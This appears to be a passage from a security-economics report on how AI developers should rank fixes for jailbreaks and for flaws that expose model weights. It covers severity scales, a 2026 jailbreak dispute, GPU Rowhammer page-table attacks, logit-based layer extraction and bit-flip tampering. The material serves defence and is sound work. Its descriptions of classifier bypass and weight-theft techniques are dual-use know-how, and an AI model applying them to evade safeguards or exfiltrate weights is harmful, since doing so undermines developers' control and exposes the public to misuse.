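A long repair has to start early enough to finish before the skill barrier is expected to collapse. If a closed AI model can already carry out the attack, AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag gives a rough date for when an open-weight model might do the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. A nine-month repair would have to begin two to five months before any closed model showed the skill, so the developer would have to act on a forecast rather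 than wait for a test result.

Without such a date, planning for the average wait is too risky. A hazard of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years, but the collapse has a 63% chance of coming sooner. To keep the chance of an early collapse below 10%, the developer would have to finish the repair within two and a half months, so a six-month repair is already too late. If the developer accepts a 25% chance, it has nearly seven months and can delay the start of that repair by a few weeks.

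A developer can do the slowest parts of long repairs in advance, which costs less than finishing every repair early. For W, this might mean testing error-correcting memory on a few machines and preparing the change for the rest. If that cut the remaining work from six months to two weeks, the expected number of attacks after a collapse would fall from 1 to 0.08. If the collapse never came, the developer would still avoid paying for the full repair. This approach only helps if the harm from the first attack is tolerable.

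### Harm that can't be undone

Once a model's weights have been stolen, a second theft may add little harm, so the developer should use the chance of at least one successful attack instead of the expected number. In the sudden model, that chance is 25% over twelve months and 53% over twenty-four, compared with 0.44 and 1.50 expected attacks. Using the expected number for a twenty-four-month delay would make the loss look almost three times too large.

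Irreversible harm also makes waiting for evidence much less attractive, because the first clear evidence may be the theft itself. For smartcards, ENISA gives exploitation no points if the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, because the attacker can pass the key on. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, since the buyer of a copy doesn't need to repeat the attack.

How long an attack takes matters less if its target keeps its value. ENISA gives the example of a card whose individual keys stop working within days of its owner reporting it lost. A week-long attack on those keys is useless, but even a year-long attack on a key shared by the whole system may be worthwhile. ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit on attack time, because by then operators have usually replaced the cards and may have changed the keys. For an AI model, the equivalent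 consideration is how long a stolen copy would remain useful.

### The cost of fixing too early

None of this means that every difficult finding needs an immediate fix, because a rushed one can do damage too. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out when an administrator should install a patch from a vendor. The answer is the first moment at which

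chance the patch is faulty × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a breach × cost of a breach

The left side falls over time as other people install the patch and report problems, while the right side rises as attackers get better tools. So the model already includes a falling skill barrier, at least for the first weeks after a patch comes out.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems with those 20 were found within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the longest took 500. The chance of a breach was much harder to estimate because many victims never reported attacks. The researchers therefore suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, when the discovery of faults slowed.

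An AI developer that writes its own fix can't apply this rule directly. An administrator who waits can learn from other people trying the patch, but a developer that holds back a finished fix learns nothing unless it tests the fix in the meantime.

Suppose a rushed fix has the same 18% chance of failing, a month of testing would cut that to 5%, and a failure costs $200,000. Testing then saves $26,000 on average. At the rates used above, the extra month adds about 0.0018 expected attacks in the gradual model and 0.0051 in the sudden one. Testing is therefore worth the delay unless a successful attack would do more than about $15 million of harm in the gradual model, or $5 million in the sudden one. A developer could reasonably spend a month testing a new classifier for a moderately harmful jailbreak, but not a fix for a flaw that might expose its best model.

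Releasing a fix for software on customers' machines can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) includes this risk in a game-theory model of attackers and defenders. In the model, attackers' success depended most on how fast defenders could test and write patches, and least on how fast attackers could reverse-engineer them. This risk is a reason to get customers to install patches quickly, but only a weak reason to hold back a patch that is ready.

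Timing can also change what a fix costs. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, compares installing patches on arrival with saving them for regular rounds. In its simulations, military organizations install network patches at once because they are less sensitive to cost. But both military and financial organizations save patches for individual users' computers for a regular round, because an unscheduled one is expensive. An AI developer that has to take its machines offline next quarter anyway may be able to make a hardware change then for much less than it would cost today. The developer can weigh that saving against the number of attacks expected during the wait, which the formulas give.

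The size of the budget also depends on the delay. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* shows that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss on preventing it, and at most about 37% for the kinds of spending it models. Each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the firm should stop well before its spending equals the expected loss. The limit depends on how quickly those returns diminish, and under other assumptions it can approach 100%. The 37% limit suits gradual investments, such as hardening a data center, better than a single patch that either works or doesn't.

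Suppose a difficult attack would do $2 million of harm and the developer would otherwise put off the fix for two years. With a constant attack rate of 0.02 a year, the expected loss is $80,000 and the 37% limit is about $30,000. In the gradual model, the expected loss is $433,000 and the limit is $160,000. A developer who ignored the falling barrier might reject a $100,000 fix that is worth making.

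### How much the guesses matter

The results depend heavily on *d* and *h*, especially for long delays. The table below keeps *r* at 0.02 and *R* at 2.

| Assumption | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles every 4 months | 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.61 |
| Rate doubles every 6 months | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.22 |
| Rate doubles every 12 months | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.087 |
| Rate doubles every 24 months | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
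| Collapse hazard 0.1 a year | 0.011 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Collapse hazard 0.5 a year | 0.035 | 0.44 | 1.50 |
| Collapse hazard 1 a year | 0.062 | 0.75 | 2.29 |

In the gradual model, shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 4 raises the three-month result by only about a quarter but raises the two-year result tenfold. In the sudden model, the results differ by a factor of more than five even at three months.

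The two models also differ in how much today's attack rate matters. Doubling *r* doubles every result in the gradual model. In the sudden model, with a hazard of 0.5 and a delay of a year, it raises the result by only about 4%, because nearly all the expected attacks come after the collapse. Whether a rare attack happens once in 25 years or once in 50 may therefore matter less than a team's other estimates.

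Tests of AI models offer some guidance on *d*. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model only moves that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, though the models of April 2026 then beat the trend. AISI also cites an estimate of 4.2 months for software tasks, based on results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

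These figures describe the length of tasks that models can complete, and nobody has shown that attack rates double at the same pace. Attackers may be slow to adopt new tools or content with the exploits they have, which would make *d* longer. But a small gain in ability might be enough to complete an attack that had always failed at one step. It is safer to treat the measured doubling times as the fast end of a range and to include at least one much slower value.

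There is less evidence about *h*. The base rates for public exploit code suggest a low value, but they include many flaws that were never difficult to exploit. Giving a range from 0.02 to 1 may be more honest than giving a single figure.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The hazard and attack rate in the formula are guesses, so it can make a hunch look scientific. A team that ranks by today's attack rate is also guessing, because it assumes that *h* is zero and *d* is infinite. The history of WEP and EternalBlue makes that hard to defend as a neutral choice. It is better to check whether any plausible value would change the order of the fixes than to rely on exact values.

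Suppose two fixes cost the same. One stops an easy attack that succeeds once a year and does $100,000 of harm. The other stops the difficult attack described above, which succeeds 0.02 times a year and does $2 million of harm each time. If these rates stay constant, the easy attack costs $100,000 a year and the difficult one $40,000, so the fix for the easy attack comes first, however long the delay.

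In the gradual model, fixing the easy attack still comes first for every doubling time in the table if both fixes would otherwise wait three months. If they would wait two years, the order reverses when the doubling time is shorter than about ten months. All the measured doubling times for AI are shorter than that, so the decision depends on whether attack rates will keep pace with AI ability. The team can discuss that question instead of whether the finding is "high" or "medium".

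In the sudden model, the question is similarly whether the hazard exceeds a threshold, which depends on the length of the delay. For a one-year delay, the difficult attack comes first if the hazard is above about 3% a year. The threshold is about 12% for a three-month delay and about 1.5% for a two-year delay. Deciding the one-year case only requires judging whether the hazard is clearly above 3%, not whether it is 20% or 50%.

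When the plausible range includes the point where the order reverses, a team can ask several experts. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Those experts disagreed less about probabilities than about quantities, so asking for "the chance that a non-expert can do this within a year" is better than asking for the number of future attacks. A 10% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 per year, and a 39% chance to about 0.5. The developer can estimate *R* separately from the division of the barrier.

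Experts' confidence deserves some skepticism. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they should if they recognize that their colleagues may be right. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because they overlooked the starting figure.

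Some researchers hope that language models can replace these panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes giving models the same structured evidence that human experts would get. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. On that evidence, simulated experts could help check an estimate of *h*, but a developer shouldn't rely on them for *R*.

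Careful judgment can still produce a usable scale without past attacks to support every number. Under ENISA's scheme, the laboratory has to justify each score, the product's developer can challenge it, and a certification body decides if they can't agree. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment tables as tools become cheaper and easier to get. An AI developer could likewise write down the reason for each estimate and let the engineers who own the system dispute it.

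A coarse rule often works as well as the formulas. A team can rank a fix by today's attack rate if the fix is due within three months and an attack would do limited, reversible harm. If the fix would otherwise wait more than a year, the team can rank it as if the removable parts of the barrier were already gone. At both three months and two years, this rule puts the two fixes above in the same order as the gradual model with a six-month doubling time. The rule fails when a team has many difficult findings with long delays, because it moves all of them up together. The team then needs rough estimates of *h*, *R* and the repair time to decide which to start first.

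## Ranking jailbreaks

Claude Fable 5 went off the market in June 2026 because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released it on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, for defensive work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have given those abilities to the public.

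On June 12 the US government responded to Amazon's report of a jailbreak by placing export controls on both models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked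 on the problem.

The government had reasons to worry. Nobody outside Anthropic could yet tell how broadly the technique worked, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling it minor. Fable 5's safeguards had also failed before. CNAS notes that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A company can recover from a few weeks without a product, but the damage from a major cyberattack may be permanent.

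Anthropic's best evidence came later, when it found that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the one exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. To find out whether the same technique could get more out of the model, testers would also have to try it on tasks that weaker models fail.

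The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department, and Bove (2026) calls it a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The two sides had agreed on what to do about this jailbreak but not on how to rate the next one.

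### How far past the safeguards

Part of the disagreement came from the way Anthropic sets its classifiers. They block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. As of June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

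In a follow-up post, Anthropic said the classifiers should block ransomware and other malware outright. They should also block legitimate professional work that imitates an attack, such as developing exploits or finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find counts as low-risk, although the classifiers still block a large share of such requests as part of the margin.

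Most of Amazon's report was low-risk because it concerned vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. It also included an exploit demonstration, and exploit development is on the high-risk list. By that standard, the demonstration was a real failure of the safeguards, but it would have helped an attacker very little because every model Anthropic tried could produce it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

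The same post contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means four, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

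An analyst scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Help that existing tools already give |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets and types of attack | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Success on the first or second try, with little skill at prompting | Skilled prompting and many retries |
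| Discoverability | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

The scale separates two kinds of skill that people often confuse. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter all day but produces an exploit no human could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten still needs hacking expertise.

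Under the capability gain criterion, a jailbreak that helps experts scores higher than one that helps novices, which is questionable when the worry is that a rare attack will become common. Suppose one jailbreak doubles the output of 50 expert attackers, and another lets 5,000 beginners each do a tenth of what an expert does. The first adds the equivalent of 50 experts and the second adds 500, yet the first would probably score higher. That ranking may be right for attacks on a power grid, if only experts can carry them out, but for fraud or ransomware against small companies the second jailbreak could do far more damage.

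The analyst adds the four scores and converts the sum into one of five levels. If each point on an axis stands for a constant multiple, such as a doubling of the danger, adding points is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, as the ranking rule does. If each point doubles the danger, a jailbreak that gains four points is 16 times as dangerous. A finding can gain points without reaching the next level, so a developer should keep the four scores as well as the level.

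The level from the sum is a floor. Anthropic allows analysts to raise it but not to lower it, and lists three possible reasons:

- One particular output is dangerous enough to demand a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, because it exploits something basic in how the model works.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a worse risk.

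This list of reasons is open-ended, so an analyst could raise a jailbreak's level because publication seems likely, even though a falling skill barrier isn't listed. Slow repair is listed, and it covers part of the problem because it leaves more time for the barrier to fall.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy and well known the technique is. Judging by Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would probably have been CJS-0 or close to it. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which made sense because its product was off the market until the government was satisfied. A developer ranking its own fixes should count that kind of loss, which a severity scale for jailbreaks doesn't include.

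None of the four axes directly measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. Anthropic plans to start mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and its example is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer that waited for such evidence would act only after the damage had begun.

### What happens to J's score

J, the invented cyberattack jailbreak in the example queue, scores low on discoverability because it took a specialist weeks to find, and low on ease of weaponization because it needs careful prompting and many retries. Both scores can rise. Its capability gain is high today but could fall as other tools improve.

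The scores below are illustrative and assume that each axis runs from 0 to 4. The table gives sums rather than levels because any cut-offs between levels would be guesses.

| When and what has happened | Gain | Breadth | Weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now: reported in confidence | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Six months: still secret, open-weight models nearly as able | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
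| Six months: somebody posts the prompt and a script that handles retries | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| One year: open-weight models do the same work | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |
| One year: prompt is public and works on the developer's newest model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The fall in capability gain is based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If J stays secret and the lag holds, J becomes less important every month until it drops out of the queue. Waiting for that is risky. If the hazard rate for J becoming public is 0.5 a year, there is a 22% chance that it gets out within six months, while it still gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If somebody posted the prompt and script tomorrow, the sum would rise from 7 to 13.

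Developers replace their models every few months, and weaknesses can persist from one version to the next. A developer might leave a jailbreak unfixed because other available models have caught up with the old one, but the same jailbreak may work on a new model that is far ahead of them. Developers should therefore test unfixed jailbreaks against each new model before release and score them again, including those marked CJS-0.

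J's score today also depends heavily on the person who reported it keeping it secret. Confidential reporting keeps a technique from spreading, but it doesn't stop other people from finding it themselves. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours in April 2026. A simple trick that a trusted researcher reports in confidence fits both ends of the discoverability axis, because it is confidential but also easy to find, and ease of discovery matters more for ranking.

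A team can score J twice, once as it stands and once as if the recipe were public. J would score 7 and 13, so its current score depends on the recipe staying secret. A second jailbreak that scores 7 because it works on only a few tasks might rise only to 8. The two are equally severe today, but J deserves the earlier fix if both would otherwise wait for months.

### When other tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates shrinking capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In two of its three hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could. In the third, a model finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing each time, but in the third the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

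This is the right approach for ranking fixes because blocking a jailbreak prevents only the attacks that people couldn't carry out some other way. An attacker who loses access to one model will use another if it works as well. A harmful ability can therefore score low, because it may have spread so widely that one developer's fix no longer makes a difference.

The method underrates jailbreaks when developers use each other's weaknesses as the baseline. Suppose two companies have equally capable models with strong safeguards, and a researcher finds a separate jailbreak for each. Each company can point out that attackers could use the other's jailbroken model instead. Both findings then score zero, even though fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. This case is plausible, since FAR.AI broke two of the four frontier models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)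 for under $300 each.

Anthropic's draft measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond scanners, public exploit tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read to include a rival's jailbroken model. For AI models, it would be safer if the baseline included only what they do without a jailbreak, plus what open-weight models do once users remove their safeguards. A rival's jailbroken model should be left out because the rival can still fix it if it is hosted, which isn't possible for open weights that people have already downloaded.

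The step from 1 to 0 in capability gain is also much larger than any other. In the table, J scores 11 with a capability gain of 1 after somebody posts the prompt. An analyst who thinks the gain is 0 would rate it CJS-0 and close the finding. Two careful people could easily differ by one point when comparing a model with "widely available" tools, and the person deciding usually works for the company that would have to pay for the fix.

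### Other scales and their critics

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty program for AI models, scores jailbreaks very differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each one a number from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *vendors* + 0.15 × *models* + 0.3 × *subjects* + 0.3 × *quality*)

The first three terms are the shares of the tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works. The last is the average quality of the output. 0DIN's example works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, and scores 6.95.

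Suppose 0DIN tried J on 15 models from six vendors and found that it worked on one, couldn't be redirected to subjects other than cyberattacks, and produced output of 90% quality. J would score about 3.2, nearly all of it from quality. A crude prompt that worked on everything with 60% quality would score 8.8.

The formula has no term for the skill an attacker needs, so J would still score 3.2 after somebody turned it into a one-click tool. That suits a bounty program, which should pay for what a technique does rather than how clever it is, because a copied prompt works equally well however long it took to invent. The formula also doesn't mark J down for being difficult. But the score doesn't show whether thousands of people could use a jailbreak now or only its inventor can.

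0DIN and Anthropic also treat other companies' models in nearly opposite ways. 0DIN gives a technique a higher score if it works on many vendors' models, because fixing one model leaves the others exposed. Anthropic's CJS gives it a lower score if other models provide the same help. Both can be reasonable, since 0DIN measures how many defenses a technique beats, while CJS measures how much more help an attacker gets by beating one of them. A developer ranking its own fixes needs the CJS measure, but a high 0DIN score is a good reason to warn other companies.

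0DIN uses its framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month, so the framework is at least workable at that volume. 0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model besides the few it considers too easy to jailbreak. This requirement is a rough version of Anthropic's baseline and is much easier to check.

CNAS proposes a different set of axes for a process run by the US government. Universality and diffusion roughly match CJS's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the output is, including whether attackers could get it elsewhere. Depth is new, and rates whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Any scale should include depth now that agents can run whole attacks, because a jailbreak that holds for a 20-hour task replaces almost all of the attacker's labor, while one that fails after a single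 answer leaves the attacker with most of the work. CJS captures depth only indirectly, through breadth and ease of weaponization.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those labels resemble three of the four CJS axes, but they don't show whether the Forum scores them the same way or how it treats a technique that is hard to find. The Forum's backing could matter more than any change of axes. Its testimony to Congress lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic hadn't named Meta or OpenAI as partners in its draft.

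Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, welcomes the CJS criteria but objects that they leave out where the model is running. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is a much smaller problem than jailbreaking a model that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is the same. The essay predicts that most organizations won't add this context themselves, just as most never adjusted CVSS scores for their own systems.

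The objection is strong when an attacker turns a deployed system against its owner, as in prompt injection, but weaker for J. Someone who jailbreaks a model to plan an attack is usually working from their own account, and the victim is somebody else. The risk therefore depends on the tools that come with the attacker's account, not on what a bank's chatbot can reach. A developer could reasonably rate J lower for a plain chat product than for a coding agent that can run commands.

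Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale that rates their models, and would prefer to move the work to a body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The essay's author is a founding member of that project.) The Forum's members sell most of the models being rated, so its proposal doesn't answer this concern. A government scale wouldn't be neutral either, because the government was one of the two parties in June. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, which would at least address the problem of companies citing each other's weaknesses. Outside assessors could concentrate on the findings that a developer wants to close because it sees no capability gain, rather than check every score.

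### How reports reach the developer

A developer can only rank jailbreaks it hears about, and researchers often have trouble reporting them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google offers a "thumbs-down" button in its products, but researchers can't use it to describe a method and get no confirmation that anyone has read the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

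Where programs exist, most require a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's program for biological and similar weapons bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Its newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is far more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit without an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the program because of government pressure, not because cyber risks are worse.

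These arrangements affect the ranking as well as the number of reports. J's discoverability is zero only while the person who found it stays quiet. A researcher who gets no answer may publish to force a repair, and one who gets no money may sell the technique. Either would suddenly remove J's skill barrier. A developer can reduce this risk without changing the model, by answering reports, agreeing on a publication date and keeping to it. If a report has gone unanswered for a month, the jailbreak's discoverability score should go up.

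A technique that works on one company's model often works on another's, so agreements that keep a finding secret forever can leave other developers exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses under an agreement signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Companies outside the group, including SpaceXAI, aren't party to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected developer under a limited embargo. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports to CERT/CC, may be an early version of one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rubrics, and they support CJS as a start.

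Both authors have an interest in better treatment for outside testers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does such testing. But their complaint about grading is hard to dismiss. In their experience, companies dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. A researcher who can't see the rubric can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak finding or an expensive fix.

### What a classifier fix is worth

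Fixing J means retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. This is relatively quick for a hosted model, and Anthropic took less than three weeks. The larger problem comes afterward, when the classifier blocks harmless requests by mistake. The Resilient Cyber essay describes how its author's search for recent papers on jailbreaks set off the classifier. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so users get a weaker answer instead of none.

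Unlike engineering time, the cost of wrongly flagged requests continues for as long as the classifier runs. Suppose a coding service handles five million requests a day, a new classifier wrongly flags another 0.2% of them, and each mistake wastes a minute of a programmer's time. That is 10,000 requests and about 167 hours a day, or about $300,000 a month at $60 an hour. Programmers fixing security flaws would lose some of those hours, which can leave other software exposed for longer.

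The benefit is harder to estimate. Anthropic's new classifier still misses the reported technique in a little under 1% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, which a script could make in minutes. But attempts aren't independent, repeated blocks may draw the developer's attention, and Anthropic expects the rare answers that get through to lack useful detail. A developer should measure the benefit by letting testers retry as often as an attacker would, instead of relying on the rate for single attempts.

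A bigger uncertainty is whether attackers can get around the fix by changing the technique slightly. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so a different prompt might still work. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof means that some bypass always exists, but it doesn't show that one is easy to find, which is what matters for ranking fixes.

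Experience suggests that the effort a jailbreak takes can both fall and rise. By January 2026, one of Anthropic's defenses had withstood 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. The next month, AISI developed a stronger attack. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. As with a software patch, testers who know about the fix should try to get around it before the developer closes the issue.

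The choice is often between a narrow classifier that catches the reported prompt and a broad one that also catches variants of it. Suppose the narrow one would stop 40% of J's attacks and cost honest users $100,000 a month, while the broad one would stop 80% and cost them $300,000. If J is likely to cause less than $250,000 of harm a month, neither is worth running. The narrow one is better between $250,000 and $500,000, and the broad one is better above that.

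While J is secret and difficult, its expected harm probably falls in the lowest range. Publication could move it to the highest within a day. To prepare for that, the developer can train and test the broad classifier now, leave it switched off, and turn it on if the prompt appears in public or if it finds through monitoring that other people are using the technique. Anthropic can already adjust the size of its safety margin in a similar way. Preparing the classifier takes some engineering time, but honest users face its false alarms only once J has become dangerous enough to justify them.

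## Ranking flaws that expose or alter model weights

A developer can leave J's classifier switched off until the prompt appears in public, because blocking the attack at that point still prevents most of the harm. No such late fix works for stolen weights, because the developer can't shut down, retrain or monitor the thief's copy. The copy runs without the classifiers that guard the hosted model, and the thief can train it to stop refusing requests, so a single theft gives access to everything those safeguards block.

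The harm from misuse shrinks as the model ages. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, a stolen model gives criminals an advantage over open-weight models for roughly that long. Suppose the extra harm from misuse starts at $20 million a month and falls steadily to zero over six months. A theft on release day costs about $60 million, and a theft three months later costs about $15 million.

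A flaw in the machines outlasts any one model, though. The developer loads a newer model onto them every few months, which raises the possible harm again. For W, *H* should therefore reflect the strongest model that will run on those machines before the repair is finished. A state that wants to learn from a rival's work may also value a copy of a model long after criminals have lost interest in it.

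Theft is one of four kinds of flaw that put weights at risk, and the others are easier to recover from.

| Flaw | Access the attacker needs | Can the developer undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the file | A way into machines that hold it, or an insider | No |
| Partial reconstruction | An ordinary customer account | No, but the loss is small |
| Tampering | A way to change the stored file or the GPU's memory | Yes, by reloading a clean copy once someone notices |
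| Backdoor from training | Influence over text the developer trains on | Partly, through more training or a fresh start |

### Theft and reconstruction

In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to steal model weights and estimated which attackers could use each. These details come from a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

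W is only one way to steal the weights, so fixing it prevents few thefts while easier routes stay open. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although developers will probably move toward keeping them only in data centers. A developer whose weights are still on laptops should fix that before W. W becomes a higher priority as the easier routes close.

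GPUBreach is the attack most like W. Lin and colleagues needed only an ordinary program on the same GPU as the model, with error correction off. A GPU's page tables record which memory each program may use. The attacker arranges memory so that an entry in its own page table sits where a bit is likely to flip, then flips the bit to make the entry point to another page table. The program can then rewrite its own permissions and read everything in the GPU's memory, including the weights. Cloud companies rent out this type of GPU, so the main obstacle is expertise. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, which is a poor guide to what a frontier developer could lose.

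Whether such an attack threatens a developer's best model depends on the memory chips. The GPU in the study uses GDDR6 memory, while server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use a stacked type called HBM. Nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on HBM in a GPU when Lin and colleagues wrote *GPUBreach*. But their paper *GPUHammer* notes that laboratory tests with special equipment had already flipped bits in an older version of HBM. A developer that keeps its best model on HBM can rank W lower for now, but should score it again as soon as someone publishes an attack on HBM.

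An attacker can reconstruct part of a model without breaking in. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 each, using ordinary customer access. That layer turns a list of *n* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because each list of scores is computed from only *n* numbers, at most *n* of the lists can be linearly independent, even though the vocabulary has far more than *n* tokens. The researchers sent more than *n* random prompts and used standard linear algebra to count the independent lists, which revealed *n*. The same calculation gave them the layer's weights, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

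OpenAI's interface returned only the top few scores for each prompt, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used this to push tokens into the top group a few at a time and work out the remaining scores. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The harm was modest because one layer is a small part of a model and can't run by itself. But a flaw like this still belongs near K in the queue, because any customer can exploit it once the method is public, and because the developer can fix it by changing an interface.

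### Tampering and backdoors

GPUHammer produced eight bit flips across four banks of memory, but a single flip was enough to ruin a model. The models that Lin and colleagues tested stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

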